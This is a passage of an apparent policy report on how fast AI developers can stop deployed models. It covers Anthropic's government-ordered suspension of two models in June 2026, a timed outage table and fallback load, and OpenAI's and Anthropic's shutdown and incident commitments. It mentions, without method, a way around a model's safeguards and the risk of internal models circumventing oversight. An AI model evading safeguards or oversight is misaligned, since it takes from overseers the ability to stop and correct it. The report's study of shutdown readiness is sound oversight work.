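Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case of a developer halting models in public use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's order, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* reports that the order took effect immediately. Halting the models still took most of an evening.

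Notices that Anthropic and its business partners posted that night trace the halt from one company to the next. The outage tracker IsDown preserves Anthropic's notice in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has the notice from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to Anthropic's models. Another tracker, Pingoru, recorded the notices of two customers. Its *Notion incident* (2026) has the one from Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, and its *Netlify incident* (2026) has the one from Netlify, which hosts websites.

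| Eastern time | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive | – |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic posts that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's test requests to Fable 5 begin to fail | 4 h 38 min |
| 11:04 pm | Notion posts that it has disabled Fable 5 | 5 h 43 min |
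| 4:25 am | Netlify posts that requests to Fable 5 are failing | 11 h 4 min |

Willison's requests kept working for more than an hour after Anthropic announced that it had suspended access, so a regulator checking compliance should send test requests, as he did, rather than rely on an announcement. The AWS notice shows only that Anthropic had asked for the halt, because it does not give the time AWS completed it. The customers' notices show when the customers told their users, which may be well after the model stopped working for those customers.

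Customers mostly had to fall back on the older Opus 4.8. Notion switched its users' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Requests to Fable 5 through Netlify failed. Netlify marked its incident "resolved" on 15 June while Fable 5 was still unavailable everywhere, so that status does not always mean the service is back.

Users displaced from Fable 5 may have overloaded the older model, Opus 4.8. IsDown's list of Anthropic incidents (2026) includes elevated errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison's requests to Fable 5 began to fail. The timing suggests a link, but IsDown gives no cause, and Opus 4.8 had had similar trouble earlier that week. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing both models' traffic for that evening, which would also be a rare measurement of a fallback under real load.

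Anthropic restored access to the models in stages. In late June, the Commerce Secretary allowed it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 followed on 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not exclude foreign nationals on the first night, but two weeks later it could serve a short list of approved organisations. If it had prepared such a list beforehand, it might have kept essential users online.

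The halt is better evidence that Anthropic can carry out a stop than that it would decide to order one. Anthropic complied while disputing the government's reasons, and argued that a narrow way around a model's safeguards should not lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people use. It presumably would not have ordered the halt itself. How quickly it obeyed the government is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it would act on an alert from its own staff.

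### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI's time limits appear in posts and reports about one incident, but not in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which is meant to satisfy the California law SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's definition of loss of control includes being unable to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", but its section on incidents sets no time limit for shutting down a model and does not mention drills.

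That section describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for detecting incidents, judging their severity and notifying the right teams. Response teams then investigate and, if necessary, contain the incident. The framework draws on standards including ISO/IEC 42001 and has the same limitation. Staff could have followed such a plan on 27 June and still let the evaluation continue.

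The framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, though in some cases it covers internal models for the risk that they circumvent oversight. Adding the 30-minute rule to the framework would turn an internal expectation into a commitment that California could enforce under SB 53. OpenAI might be reluctant to add it after missing the limit in September.

After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarts deserves as much attention as the others, because the July attack followed a restart. A simple safeguard would be to require approval from someone outside the team whose evaluation is on hold.

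Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The change concerns training, so it does not affect Anthropic's technical ability to withdraw a deployed model, but whether to stop now depends more on the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time. Anthropic says its monitoring is meant to detect and shut down attacks on Fable 5's safeguards "quickly", but it does not give a figure.

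Both companies could publish much better figures by measuring the rollbacks they already carry out. On 9 July 2025, a faulty code change at OpenAI disrupted one of its models and ChatGPT's search function. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes how the company rolled the change back. The incident lasted 55 minutes. Because the fault was in the serving software, the incident does not show how long it takes to restore an earlier model, which took about 24 hours for GPT-4o. But a developer that runs a large service must reverse faulty changes fairly often. If it recorded when each fault began, when staff noticed it, when they decided to act and when the last user recovered, it would collect dozens of measured rollbacks without staging any drills.
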